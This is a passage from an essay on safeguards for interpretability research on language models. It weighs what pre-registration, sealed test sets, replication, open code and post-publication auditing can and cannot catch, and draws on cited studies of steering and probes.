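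**A registered test can still rest on a false assumption.** This is the most serious objection to pre-registration, and the interpretability studies contain several examples. Sion's probe couldn't read simple labels, the steering-grid rule couldn't detect its own example, and Li and Sreedhar's counter missed the girls' names. Pinto rechecked an entire set of registered plans and found possible outcomes that no part of the code could have produced. One registered requirement, that steering beat random directions before a model entered the study, had never been applied. Applying it later removed one of the results. Pinto also reports that the registered formula for how the effective strength shifts from chat to agents failed on new models.

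Pre-registration can fix in advance the assumptions and tests that Lin and Liu want papers to disclose. Before registering, teams can also run the full analysis on made-up data, once with a planted effect and once without. This would catch a decision rule that can't detect an effect, or one that reports an effect every time. But pre-registration can't make a false identification assumption true. If patching the calm direction works through a hidden pathway, a registered experiment will measure that effect as reliably as an unregistered one.

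### Other safeguards

Other safeguards catch some of the problems that pre-registration misses.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | A claim or analysis that changed after the results | A bad assumption in the plan |
| Sealed test set | A setting that did well by luck in development | A flaw that the development and test data share |
| Independent replication | Mistakes and choices specific to one team | A flaw in a method that both teams use |
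| Open code | Programming errors and unreported exclusions | Experiments the team ran and deleted |
| Continuous auditing | Problems that someone notices after publication | Problems that nobody looks for |

A sealed test set works best when someone outside the research team holds it. Sion stored the test files separately, fixed the probe and baselines beforehand, and logged each access, but says the seal relied on procedure because an administrator could have opened the files. An outside group could instead hold the texts, receive a team's direction and code, and return only a score. Li and Sreedhar have reserved a final test by training more models from new random seeds, which they are leaving unexamined until a registered replication.

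Replication has exposed large problems in other fields. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe a project that set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers in cancer biology. None of the papers gave a complete enough protocol to follow. The effects in the 50 experiments it repeated were on average 85% smaller than the original ones. Detailed registrations would help even if nobody doubted the researchers' honesty, because they tell other teams exactly what to repeat. Work on open models should be easier to replicate than work on living cells, since everyone can use the same weights, but a second team that reuses flawed prompts will reproduce the flawed result.

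Open code makes errors easier to find. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen released a script that recomputes every number in their paper from the saved replies and stops if one doesn't match. Such a script can confirm how many replies a detector flagged, but not that the detector measured the right thing. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams found that NeurIPS papers increasingly mention GitHub, a site for sharing code, though they accept that these mentions are only a rough sign that others could repeat the work.

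Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want checking to continue after publication. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that reached opposite conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a shared site for failed replications, partial results and criticisms, which now tend to get lost in chat servers and on social media. Guidelines would develop from what people learn there.

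They also propose tracking which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. Suppose several papers about calm rely on the same judge model, and someone discovers that the judge rates short replies as calmer. Researchers could then use the tracking system to find every claim that needs another look. A pre-registration can't do this, because it records only what the team knew beforehand.

Lan and colleagues warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong, so they want guidelines to inform judgement rather than replace it. Their platform is still a proposal, and it would depend on researchers checking other people's work, which earns them less credit than publishing their own.
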